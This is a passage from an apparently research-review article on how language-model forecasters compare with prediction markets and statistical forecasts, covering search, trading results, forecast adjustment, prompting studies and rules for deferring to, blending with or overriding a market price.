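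Prices on Manifold also became more accurate over time. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that the market's Brier score on 208 questions fell from about 0.23 at the earliest dates to 0.098 at close. Some of the early error arose because about a quarter of the questions had no trades by the earliest dates. For those, Douven used the opening price, which is 50% unless the question's creator changes it.

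An early market price can be inaccurate and still hard to beat, because other forecasts made at the same time may be just as inaccurate. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared Kalshi's temperature markets with the US public weather forecast. Both improved as the day approached, but the market was more accurate throughout, and its error was still 11% lower on the final morning. To beat an early price, a model needs information that traders have not yet used.

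It is also unclear whether a market's age matters apart from its price. Prices tend to move toward 0% or 100% as the outcome becomes clear, so the early markets and the near-even markets overlap.

### When the model strongly disagreed

Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts with search. Among these, its forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was in 55 of 68 cases (80.9%) on near-even markets, but in only 16 of 81 (19.8%) on near-certain ones.

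The second result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. If the market gives an outcome less than a 10% chance, a model can differ by more than 20 points only by giving it a much higher chance, and the model's forecast ends up closer than the market's only if the outcome happens. With accurate prices, such outcomes should have happened in no more than about 8 of the 81 cases, but they happened in 16. The markets where Opus 4.5 disagreed this much were therefore ones where the favorite was unusually likely to lose.

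The model raised the chance of the unlikely outcome far too much, the same error as treating every suspected broken leg as a real one. Its skill score on these cases was −0.720, which implies that it typically gave that outcome a chance of nearly 60%. A forecast of 20% would have beaten the market.

These numbers are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the subgroups, and the forecasts within them are not independent. A market can appear up to five times, so the 68 near-even disagreements could come from as few as 14 markets, and the 16 surprises from as few as four. The lead just after opening is also uncertain. If Opus 4.5 and the market typically differed by about 25 points, its estimated lead of 0.04 is only about twice the standard error. Opus 4.5 was also the best of ten models, so its lead may partly reflect chance. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

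### Subjects, and when searching hurt

The 150 markets were divided equally among five subjects. The last two columns compare each model's skill score with and without search.

| Subject | Opus 4.5's skill score, with search | Models that search helped | Average change from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | +0.294 | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Macroeconomics | +0.163 | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Science and technology | −0.154 | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
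| Politics | −0.379 | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |
| Financial markets | −0.609 | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |

None of the ten models beat the market on questions about politics or financial markets. Lee and colleagues suggest that useful information about these subjects is harder to find on the public web. That is plausible, but each subject has only 30 markets, and a subject with many near-certain prices would produce very negative skill scores even if the models' errors were small.

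Search mattered most in macroeconomics, where Opus 4.5 scored about −1.41 without it and +0.16 with it. Search also helped every model a great deal just before close, when the news may already make the outcome fairly clear.

In politics, search made most models worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. Across all subjects, search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and stage, three of them just after opening. Lee and colleagues think that unreliable or conflicting articles may make a model overconfident. Another possibility is that a model without news stays close to "probably not", which is a good guess when 73% of markets resolve "no", and a vivid article might move its forecast away from that guess.

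More searching did not reliably help either. Opus 4.5 scored −0.811 when it ran one to three searches, +0.109 with four to seven, and −0.115 with 13 or more. The model decided when to stop, so these scores don't show how many searches are best. It may have stopped early when the answer looked obvious, as in the near-certain markets where every model scored badly.

### Tests without search

Two other recent studies asked models to forecast from memory, and neither identifies questions on which the models beat the market. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no other information provided. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only a little better than the 0.216 they would have scored by forecasting the base rate every time.

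Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices, so their results by subject don't show where a model beats the market. Three of the four Claude models did worst on sports, but Opus 4.5 did best against Kalshi's prices on that subject. These results come from different models with different access to search, but both could be true of a single model, because traders also find sports hard to predict.

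To make the comparison fair, Douven compared each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended. A later price would favor the market because it could reflect events that a model without search has no information about. Even so, all 15 models did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high.

These ratios have the same weakness as skill scores. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.328 against the market's 0.204, a ratio of 1.61. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273 against 0.132, a ratio of 2.06. The gaps are nearly the same, 0.124 and 0.141, even though the second ratio looks much worse.

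Douven concludes that traders are much better at pooling information than language models are. The results support a narrower conclusion, because all 15 models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The newer models did so even though they may have seen some of the answers, since many of the questions resolved before their training ended. The models' instructions were to think briefly and not to search. Forecasters this weak would lose to almost any reasonable price, so the test is little evidence of how an agent that can read the news would do.

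### Newer models

Some newer models have beaten market prices by a small margin, but they were shown the price, so their results are not comparable with Opus 4.5's. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and prompt on Kalshi and Polymarket questions. Five combinations, including ones with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were significantly more accurate than the price, and eleven were significantly less accurate. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest lead, 0.008.

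Most models again did badly when they disagreed strongly with the price. Gu and colleagues found that seven of a separate set of twelve mostly older models were on the winning side more than half the time when they differed slightly from the market, but less than 30% of the time when they differed by about 50 points. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such decline, but they rarely differed much from the price. Gemini 3 was within 15 points of it on 94% of its forecasts.

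Part of this decline is expected. A model that differs from the market by 50 points is often betting against a strong favorite, and such bets usually lose even when the market overprices the favorite.

### Trading records

Trading profit doesn't measure forecast accuracy. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the market price implies a 50% chance, a model forecasts 90%, and the true chance is 60%. The model's forecast is much worse than the market's, but a trader who follows it and buys at 50 cents makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract. The trader only has to be right about the direction, while an override also has to be about the right size. An accurate forecaster can also lose money through fees or badly sized bets.

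In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting capital. Opus 4.5, the best forecaster in Lee and colleagues' test, lost 25.9% over 886 trades.

Trading costs probably explain some of these losses. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents on a contract worth at most a dollar. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of markets, including temperature markets like those that beat the public weather forecast. On Polymarket, where they could look for their own markets, the same six models lost only 1.1% on average over a month, but they traded much less there, and one made no trades.

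In a smaller trial, Gu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 on Kalshi for 26 days and turned $200 into $361, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. They had excluded some kinds of market that models handle badly and stopped trading three hours before each outcome. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm. A single month of trading with $200 is little evidence either way.

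One of the trades shows how a model can find a pricing error. In April 2026, a Kalshi market asked whether President Trump would sign any executive orders from April 19 to 25. The price for "yes" was 66%, and many news stories covered a recent order on mental illness. Gemini 3 identified that Trump had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count, and estimated the chance at 31%. By April 27, the price of "no" had risen to 99 cents.

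Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by the founder of an AI forecasting company that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is only his own account, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to share their results. He did not expect to repeat those returns, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

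## Can language models improve a statistical model's output?

Language models can improve a statistical forecast when they have relevant information that the forecast leaves out, but a better statistical model could often have provided part of the gain. In the broadest test, Murphy ran his agent on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, counting a question twice if it appeared in both months. Half were market questions, and the rest were data questions, which mostly ask whether a number such as a share price or a temperature will be higher on a later date.

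He compared the agent with a baseline that uses no language model. On market questions, the baseline repeats the market price. On data questions, it gives the base rate for that type of question, such as 58% that a share price will rise and 1% that a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%.

| Questions | Baseline | Baseline's Brier Index | Agent's Brier Index | Gain | Brier scores, baseline → agent |
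|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Market price | 81.5 | 83.8 | +2.3 | 0.034 → 0.026 |
| Data | Base rate | 58.3 | 62.7 | +4.5 | 0.174 → 0.139 |

The gain over base rates is statistically significant, but the gain over market prices is not. In October the agent did 0.1 points worse than the market price, and in November it did 5.1 points better. The Brier Index makes the two gains look more similar than they are, because its square root enlarges differences between scores that are already good. Measured by Brier scores, the gain over base rates was more than four times the gain over market prices.

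Base rates are easier to beat because they ignore the details of the question. Every temperature question gets the same 56%, whether someone asks it in spring or autumn. A market price already reflects much of what traders know about the event, and the prices in this test were so accurate that they left little room for improvement.

### How the agent updates its estimate

The agent keeps written notes on the evidence as it searches, but it doesn't use a formula to turn those notes into a probability. Murphy averages five runs and then applies a small correction fitted to other questions.

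The written notes greatly improved some models' scores. An agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on the market questions without the notes, worse than the price it was shown, and 84.2 with them (before the final correction). Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.1 to 83.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 80 with or without the notes, slightly below the price.

Murphy doesn't know exactly why the notes helped only the Gemini models, but the notes made their forecasts more consistent. The typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's five forecasts on a market question fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reducing noise, which also helped human forecasters in tournaments.

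He also tried replacing the model's free judgment with a formula based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen (a), and again if it were not (b). The formula then added up the evidence:

new log odds = old log odds + α × ln((a + 0.5) / (b + 0.5))

The factor α shrinks each update because articles often repeat the same evidence. Suppose the forecast is 30%, and the model rates an article 8 if the event will happen and 3 if it won't. With α = 1, the forecast rises to 51%. With α = 0.35, the value that worked best for the most accurate version, it rises to 37%.

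On 80 questions, the starting forecasts scored 63.1 on the Brier Index, the best version of the formula scored 65.7, and the model's free judgment on the same evidence scored 70.4. The formula's inputs were rough ratings by a language model, which are much poorer material than the test scores and grades in the studies Meehl reviewed. That difference may explain why the result seems to contradict his finding that formulas combine evidence at least as well as experts do.

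### How much did the language model contribute?

Some of the gain over base rates came from ordinary statistics. Murphy's system doesn't use a language model for questions about temperatures at French weather stations. It looks up temperatures within ten days of the target date in about 14 earlier years, and its forecast is roughly the share of those days that were warmer than the threshold. Murphy chose this method because language models struggled with seasonal data.

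The temperature questions may account for more than half of the gain. If about half of them resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 56% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.15 for the system. Temperature questions made up a fifth of the data outcomes, so this difference alone would account for 0.02 of the total improvement of 0.035.

For economic series such as interest rates, the agent also received an estimate from a simple trend model. On share prices, it scored 49.6, no better than forecasting 50% every time. The test is good evidence that the whole system beats base rates, but much weaker evidence that the language model's judgment does.

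### Revising a forecast of ticket sales

Forecasting a quantity is closer to what demand planners do. *Context is Key*, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of language models on such tasks and paired series of numbers with relevant written information. Because its designers chose cases in which the numbers alone were not enough for a forecast, it could test whether models can use written information, but not how often such information improves an ordinary business forecast.

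In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise a statistical forecast. The forecast comes from TimesFM, a general-purpose model trained on many kinds of numerical series. The researchers work at the travel company Trip.com and tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route.

The agent can multiply, add to or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days. It cannot alter past sales or the original forecast, so anyone can later compare the original with the revised version. Each revision must include evidence and a confidence rating, which is 0.9 if two strong pieces of evidence agree and 0.3 if the only support is a user's instruction. The agent should not adjust for an event that the base forecast already accounts for.

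The agent sets the size of a change mainly from past sales. Before New Year 2026, for example, it found that sales were 808 on January 1, 2025 and 1,337 on the following working day. Because the base forecast showed no holiday dip, the agent multiplied the forecasts for January 1 and 2 by the ratio of those figures, 0.60. For the Spring Festival, when sales fall by different amounts each day, it replaced the forecasts with values based on the previous year's festival.

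Liao and colleagues compared the agent with TimesFM and with Prophet, a widely used statistical program, and gave Prophet the holiday dates. The table shows average absolute errors over 126 days, in arbitrary units because the company rescaled its sales figures. The row for other days is calculated from the other figures.

| Period | TimesFM | Agent | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3 days) | 304 | 28 | 241 |
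| Spring Festival (9 days) | 743 | 89 | 509 |
| Qingming Festival (3 days) | 324 | 169 | 199 |
| Labor Day (5 days) | 516 | 59 | 188 |
| Other days (106) | 204 | 205 | 153 |
| All days | 260 | 186 | 183 |

The agent reduced TimesFM's error by 29%, and all of the improvement came from the 20 holidays. Over the whole period, the agent was no better than Prophet, because TimesFM's forecasts for ordinary days were poor and the agent barely changed them. Having the agent revise Prophet's forecasts instead might have combined Prophet's accuracy on ordinary days with the agent's on holidays. The agent's mean percentage error was clearly lower than Prophet's, at 19% against 27%, but this measure gives extra weight to low-sales days such as holidays.

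The agent's largest improvement came from reusing the previous year's Spring Festival sales. A short program with a holiday calendar might have done as well, but Liao and colleagues did not test one. Holidays recur, as promotions do, so a statistical model can also learn their effects. The test covered one air route and four holidays, which is too few to show how often the agent would make a serious mistake.

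The agent can also store lessons from its past errors, but there is little evidence that this helps. In one ordinary week, the lessons slightly raised the average error, from 172 to 176. In the next week, they reduced it from 93 to 60. By then the agent's notes showed sales running increasingly far above the base forecast, which gave it a good reason to raise the next forecast.

### Learning how large an adjustment should be

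*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) separates the judgment about direction from the choice of size. Its base forecast comes from Chronos-2, another general-purpose forecasting model, which receives only the past values of the series. A language model, GPT-5 mini, also receives related information, such as weather, promotions or forecasts of electricity demand.

For each period, the language model gives each piece of information one of five labels, from a strong downward effect to a strong upward one. It then turns the labels into a numerical adjustment, which is the same for every period with the same combination of labels. The adjustment can be any size, but the model uses up to five similar past cases, and the adjustments that worked in them, as a guide.

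The system builds this record after the outcomes are known. Suppose sales beat the forecast during a promotion in rainy weather. The promotion may have had a larger effect than the model expected, or the rain may have had a smaller one. The language model proposes four alternative sets of labels and works out the adjustment each would produce. The system compares these adjustments and the original with the base forecast's actual error, and stores the best set of labels only if its adjustment improves on the base forecast. The stored labels can still be wrong about the cause, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge.

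The adjustments improved the base forecast on all seven datasets in the main test:

| Series | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic electricity prices | 22% | 4% |
| US (PJM) electricity prices | 29% | 14% |
| Belgian electricity prices | 6% | 3% |
| French electricity prices | 6% | 2% |
| German electricity prices | 29% | 15% |
| European electricity demand | 17% | 10% |
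| Rossmann store sales | 29% | 9% |

Squared error fell by more than absolute error, which suggests that the system helped most by shrinking large misses.

Without the stored cases, the language model was much less reliable. It raised the squared error on electricity demand by 16%. It lowered the squared error on all five price series but raised the absolute error on three of them. Storing the model's original decisions didn't solve the problem, even when the system kept only those that had improved a forecast. On store sales, that version's squared error was 59% higher than the base forecast's. Demand planners had similar trouble judging how large an adjustment to make when they raised forecasts.

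Another limitation is that the base forecast left out information the language model had. Chronos-2 can use such information directly, and when Kwon and colleagues gave it that information, the squared error fell by 37% for Nordic prices and 67% for German prices, compared with only 22% and 29% from the language model's adjustments. A company with clean, well-aligned data should therefore try giving it to the statistical model before paying for a language model to interpret it.

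The language model was more useful when the extra information was unreliable. When Kwon and colleagues shifted one input by 12 hours, the language model's adjustments beat giving the information directly to Chronos-2 on both price series. On three other tasks, including UK Covid cases and grocery orders, giving Chronos-2 the information made its forecasts worse, while the language model's adjustments reduced squared error by 3% to 7%.

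### Are language models too optimistic?

Demand planners often raised forecasts too far, and optimism is a likely reason. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a similar bias in 16 language models. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their measure is

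skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic. By this measure, 14 of the models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, by 5 and 8 points.

But the measure does not detect optimism, because it equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same when success and failure are swapped. A model that gives success a 70% chance and failure a 15% chance seems optimistic, yet its skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic. GPT-5.4 mini had a skew of +13 because its average answers were about 57% for success and 56% for failure. It gave too high a probability to whichever outcome the question named, and its average for success was only about one point higher than its average for failure.

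This is still a problem for forecasting, because the answer depends on the question's wording. Asking the question both ways and averaging the two implied probabilities would remove the inconsistency. But it is still unknown whether language models share the planners' optimism. That optimism showed up as a gap between the planners' forecasts and actual sales, and these invented scenarios have no outcomes to compare with. Cho and Koshiyama also had no human comparison group.

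The skew disappeared when a scenario included the base rate, because every model repeated that number. This suggests that the models can read a base rate they are given, but it doesn't test whether they can adjust it sensibly for the details of a case.

In another test, which comes closer to the inconsistency found in human forecasts, Cho and Koshiyama gave five models progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome. The probability should have moved steadily in one direction, but in 27% to 47% of cases it moved the wrong way at some point.

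### Does advice for human forecasters help models?

Forecasting advice written by an expert can make a language model less accurate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested dozens of instructions on 100 ForecastBench questions and compared each with a plain request for a probability. The models were from 2024 and could not search the web.

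One of the instructions came from a superforecaster. It told the model to state the odds of an event, think of two or three other statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true, and give new odds for each. The model then had to settle on final odds. This worsened the Brier score by 0.023. The models' typical score was about 0.21, only 0.04 better than always saying 50%, so the instruction cost them more than half of that advantage. (A simpler statistical test also found a loss, but it was not significant after correction for the number of instructions.)

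The instruction may have failed because it doesn't tell the model to estimate how likely the other statements are. Suppose a merger has a 30% chance of happening, and a 60% chance if regulators approve it early. If early approval is very unlikely, the 60% should have little influence on the final forecast, and a model that gives it too much weight will forecast too high. Forecasts with this instruction averaged 50%, while each model's average across all instructions was between 41% and 45%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it.

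Telling models to reason as Bayesians, starting with a probability and updating it, also made them less accurate, by 0.030. Superforecasters work in much this way, so telling a model to use a good method evidently doesn't ensure that it will use it well. Murphy's agent also updates step by step, but it searches for new evidence between steps, while these models had only the information they started with.

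Asking a model to propose several answers and pick the best made its forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.033. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking for weights alongside several estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on probability problems with a known correct answer. People can sometimes improve their accuracy by averaging several of their own guesses, but a model that lists its guesses in a single response may not benefit in the same way.

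Instructions about base rates were more promising. Asking models for the historical frequency of similar events before they considered the details improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, or roughly 5% to 7%, depending on the analysis. Human forecasters gained a similar 6% to 11% from training. However, the models' improvement was significant only in the simpler analysis, which ignored differences between questions and models. It disappeared in the main analysis of a follow-up test in which Schoenegger and colleagues combined the instruction with a request to reason step by step.

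## How should an AI forecaster choose between deferring, blending and overriding?

An agent that starts from a good base forecast should usually blend, giving the base forecast most of the weight. It should defer until it has a record of improving on forecasts of that kind, and override only when it knows a fact that settles the question. The table breaks this policy into steps. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but not the whole procedure.

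| Step | What the agent does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes its own estimate before seeing the base forecast | Tested, on models without web search |
| 2 | Lists relevant facts that the base forecast cannot contain | Inferred |
| 3 | Checks how old the base forecast is and how many people contributed to it | Participation tested, age mostly inferred |
| 4 | Defers, blends with a weight fitted to past results, or overrides for a decisive fact | Deferring and blending tested, overriding a market inferred |
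| 5 | Records both forecasts and the reason for any change, then scores them | Necessary for fitting weights, otherwise inferred |

Suppose a heavily traded market puts the chance of an event at 30%, and an agent that has not seen the price says 60%. On markets like this, Alur and colleagues found that the best weights were about two-thirds on the price and one-third on the agent, so the blend is

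(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 40%

By the midpoint rule, moving from a price of 30% to a forecast of 40% improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is above 35%. Moving to 60% improves it only if the true chance is above 45%.

### Should the agent see the price first?

An agent that plans to blend its estimate with an existing forecast should usually make the estimate before seeing that forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, had four open models forecast 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Seeing the existing forecast improved the models' own Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but it reduced the best blend's improvement over the existing forecast from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The models had moved toward the forecast they saw, reducing their average distance from it from 13 percentage points to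 7.

An AI forecaster should look at the market price before forecasting if its forecast will be used on its own. If it plans to blend its estimate with the price, it can record the estimate first and look at the price afterward.

Blending can still help when the model has already been given the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a particular word on its next earnings call.

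| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price as extra information | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

Telling the model to start from the price helped a lot, but only the blend beat the price, and by just 0.001.

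In 18 of these markets, as in the example, the price was below 50% and the model's revised forecast was above 50%. The event happened in five of them, or 28%, which is roughly what the prices implied. The model therefore had no good reason to forecast above 50% in these cases, though 18 markets are too few to prove much.

### Fitting the weight to past results

Tiwari and colleagues also tested a rule for setting the weight. The system defers completely until 150 questions have resolved. It then fits one set of weights to all of them and another to questions from the same source, such as Polymarket. If n questions from that source have resolved, the source's own weights count for

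n / (n + 50)

and the general weights count for the rest. After 50 questions from Polymarket, the two sets count equally. If the agent's best weight is 0.20 in general and 0.10 on Polymarket, the rule uses 0.15, and the forecast in the example becomes 34.5%. A last step corrects the blend if it has tended to be too high or too low.

Compared with the existing forecasts, the best single model's Brier score was 25% worse, but the blend's was 3.35% better (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size, but the interval included zero. More complicated ways of combining the forecasts were not significantly better, so a weighted average seems to be enough.

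The right weight depended heavily on how many people had contributed to the existing forecast. Tiwari and colleagues ranked markets by trading activity and crowds by number of forecasters, then divided the questions into four equal groups. The average weight on the models was 0.20 in the least active group, 0.15 and 0.08 in the next two, and 0.03 in the most active. With those weights, the forecast in the example would range from 36% in the least active group to 31% in the most active. The models had no web search, which may be why even the highest weight was below the one-third that Alur and colleagues found for an agent with search.

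An agent can calculate how much weight to give its own forecast from three averages in its records: the base forecast's Brier score, its own Brier score, and the squared difference between the two forecasts.

weight on agent = 1/2 + (base's Brier score − agent's Brier score) / (2 × average squared gap)

If an agent is exactly as accurate as the market, its forecast should get half the weight in a blend of the two. On heavily traded markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 against the market's 0.111, where lower is better, and the average squared gap between its forecasts and the market price was about 0.044. Together, these figures give its forecast a weight of 0.33.

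### If the price is ten days old

The agent should first look for a newer price. If the market has since risen to 50%, the blend becomes 53%. If the market is still at 30%, traders have had ten days to react to the news, and the blend stays at 40%.

When no newer price is available, the agent's forecast should get slightly more weight on average. On ForecastBench, a ten-day delay worsened the market's Brier score by 0.008. Adding that to the market's 0.111 raises the agent's weight from 0.33 to about 0.42, and the blend from 40% to 43%. This assumes that delay worsens the scores of heavily traded markets by about as much, and that the typical gap between agent and price stays the same. The change is small because little happens on most questions in ten days. If the agent knows of an important event since the old price was recorded, it should adjust that price for the event's estimated effect,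 much as a planner adds a promotion that the sales model left out.

There is little direct evidence on whether checking a price's age helps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built a trading agent that does not trade when prices are stale, confidence is low, trading is thin or it has too many bets on one event. They replayed 58 of its past trades under different rules. With equal stakes, trading on every disagreement lost 10.7%, and applying all the checks reduced the loss to 4.7%. The test does not separate the effect of the age check from the effects of the others.

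One of those checks, avoiding thin markets, also suits traders better than forecasters. It is hard to buy at a fair price in a thin market, but a forecaster should give its own estimate more weight there. More generally, an agent should be wary of its largest disagreements with the market. The rule that staked money in proportion to the size of the disagreement lost 55.5%, so the agent's largest disagreements were among its worst.

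### If traders have already read the article

Suppose the agent's 60% rests on a newspaper article that traders have already read. The price reflects the article, and the agent disagrees only about what it means. The closest tested case is the models without search, which also had little information that traders lacked. In the most active markets, the best weight on their forecasts was 0.03. That weight would make the agent's forecast 31%, so in practice the agent should defer to the market.

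The agent can compare the article's publication time with the price history. If the price jumped from 20% to 30% within an hour of publication, traders have probably read the article. Traders sometimes misapply news they have read, as with the executive order that President Trump signed a day too early to count. In that case, the question's exact wording is more useful to the agent than the news.

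Many of the AIA Forecaster's disagreements with the market must have rested on public news, so the average weight of one-third already allows for some old evidence. An agent that gives its own forecast less weight when its evidence is old should therefore give it more weight when it has new facts. If the agent records which kind of evidence it had in each case, it can fit a separate weight for each kind.

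### If an official announcement settles the question

Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by Friday, and on Wednesday the government announces that she has. The agent should abandon the blend and forecast about 99%. A 99% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.0001, compared with 0.36 for a forecast of 40%. Alur and colleagues found that language models often forecast 95% even when the outcome is certain, but that forecast would score only 0.0025. Averaging with an outdated price would worsen the score far more than this caution does.

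The agent should first check that the announcement comes from the original source, falls within the question's dates and meets its exact terms. It should also recheck the price. A heavily traded market should react within minutes, so if the price is still 30% an hour later, the agent has probably misread something.

Moving a forecast from 40% to 99% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above about 70%. The agent can check its records to see whether its "settled" cases are that reliable. If 18 of the last 20 turned out as expected, 90% is a better forecast than 99%. As with the false broken legs, the agent should base the size of the change on how often the cue has been right.

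### Can confidence justify an override?

The AIA Forecaster has a tested rule for overriding the average of its own ten forecasts, rather than a market price. A supervisor, another language model, reads the reasoning behind the ten forecasts and identifies where they disagree. It searches for information to resolve the disagreement, then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. The new forecast replaces the average only if the rating is high.

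| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches and acts only on high confidence | 0.1125 |
| Simple average of the ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that combines the forecasts without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |

Both supervisors without search did worse than the simple average. Alur and colleagues read their reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. Unlike them, the successful supervisor searched and ignored its less confident changes, so the test does not show which difference mattered more. Its gain was only about 1%, and extremizing the average improved the score by more than four times as much.

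In the example, the agent's 60% estimate might be the average of ten forecasts that differ on whether a trade deal needs parliament's approval. If the supervisor finds the relevant law and revises the estimate to 40% with high confidence, the blend with the market falls from 40% to 33%. If the supervisor's confidence is only medium, the estimate stays at 60%.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should override a forecast unless that confidence has been checked against outcomes. Tiwari and colleagues tested how well confidence distinguished cases where a model beat the existing forecast from cases where it did not. In pairs containing one case of each kind, the models' stated confidence ranked the two correctly 46% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A measure based on the models' past results did so 68% of the time. Agents should therefore record their confidence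 and use the outcomes to learn how often they beat the existing forecast when their confidence is high.

### Teaching an agent to abstain

An agent that declines to make its own forecast can defer to a base forecast if one is available. Lee and colleagues suggest training a system to choose between deferring, forecasting at once and searching first, but they did not build one. Research on when language models should decline to answer offers a way to score such a system. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates coverage, the share of questions a model answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. It compares methods at the same coverage because a model can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions. For forecasters, coverage would be the share of base forecasts that the agent changes.

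It is hard to recognize that a question is unpredictable when there is plenty of data to look at. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, and let them answer, search or decline. The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a separate comparison, a panel of invented numbers raised the answer rate from 24.5% to 36.8%, almost the same as the 37.6% for real numbers.

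The effect on accuracy is smaller than those figures suggest, because Aggarwal counted any answer, including 50%. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel were at least 15 points away from 50%. But the result is a good reason to list specific facts that the market price doesn't reflect, instead of judging evidence by how much of it there is.

It may also help to ask a model whether the outcome is knowable before asking for a forecast. When Aggarwal did this, the models answered no 90% of the time, and then made a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. He also trained a small model to decline, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. It then declined all of the original market questions. But the training failed when the required answer format didn't allow any reasoning. In one such test, a version of the model gave a probability for all 48 unknowable questions.

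### If every agent defers, who gathers the news?

A market price is useful because some traders look for information and act on it. If every agent copied the price, none of them would add any information to it. Economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a similar argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to, and prices would stop reflecting it.

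Studies of automated trading are mixed on whether this happens in practice. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites several that found automated trading improved prices, and one, Weller (2018), that found it can reduce information gathering.

An agent can avoid part of the problem by keeping two forecasts. In the example, it submits its independent 60% to any system that pools forecasts and uses the blended 40% for its own decisions. Submitting the blend would count the market twice. A system that treated the 40% as an independent estimate and gave it one-third of the weight would arrive at 33%, losing two-thirds of the agent's contribution. The finding by Tiwari and colleagues that models add half as much after seeing the existing forecast also supports keeping an independent estimate.

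An agent that only needs a good forecast can save money by copying the market price and leaving the search for information to others. Traders have a reason to search, because an agent that believes an event has a 40% chance can profit by buying at 30%, and its purchases push the price up. Outside markets, someone has to pay for independent estimates, as forecasting tournaments do with prizes.

The weights are also partly self-correcting. If too many agents defer, prices become less accurate and independent estimates beat them more often, so the fitted weight on those estimates rises. This works only if some agents keep making independent estimates and scoring them.

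### What if the traders are using the same model?

If many traders rely on the same language model, a forecast from an agent built on that model may match the market price only because both reflect the same error. There is good evidence that different models make similar errors, but much less evidence that those errors already determine prices.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), the most direct study of forecasts, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This doesn't prove that the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 on questions where half the events happen.

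*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides clearer evidence, from 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers controlled for the size of the true answers. Repeated runs of the same model varied almost independently around that model's average, so averaging them leaves the model's error in place.

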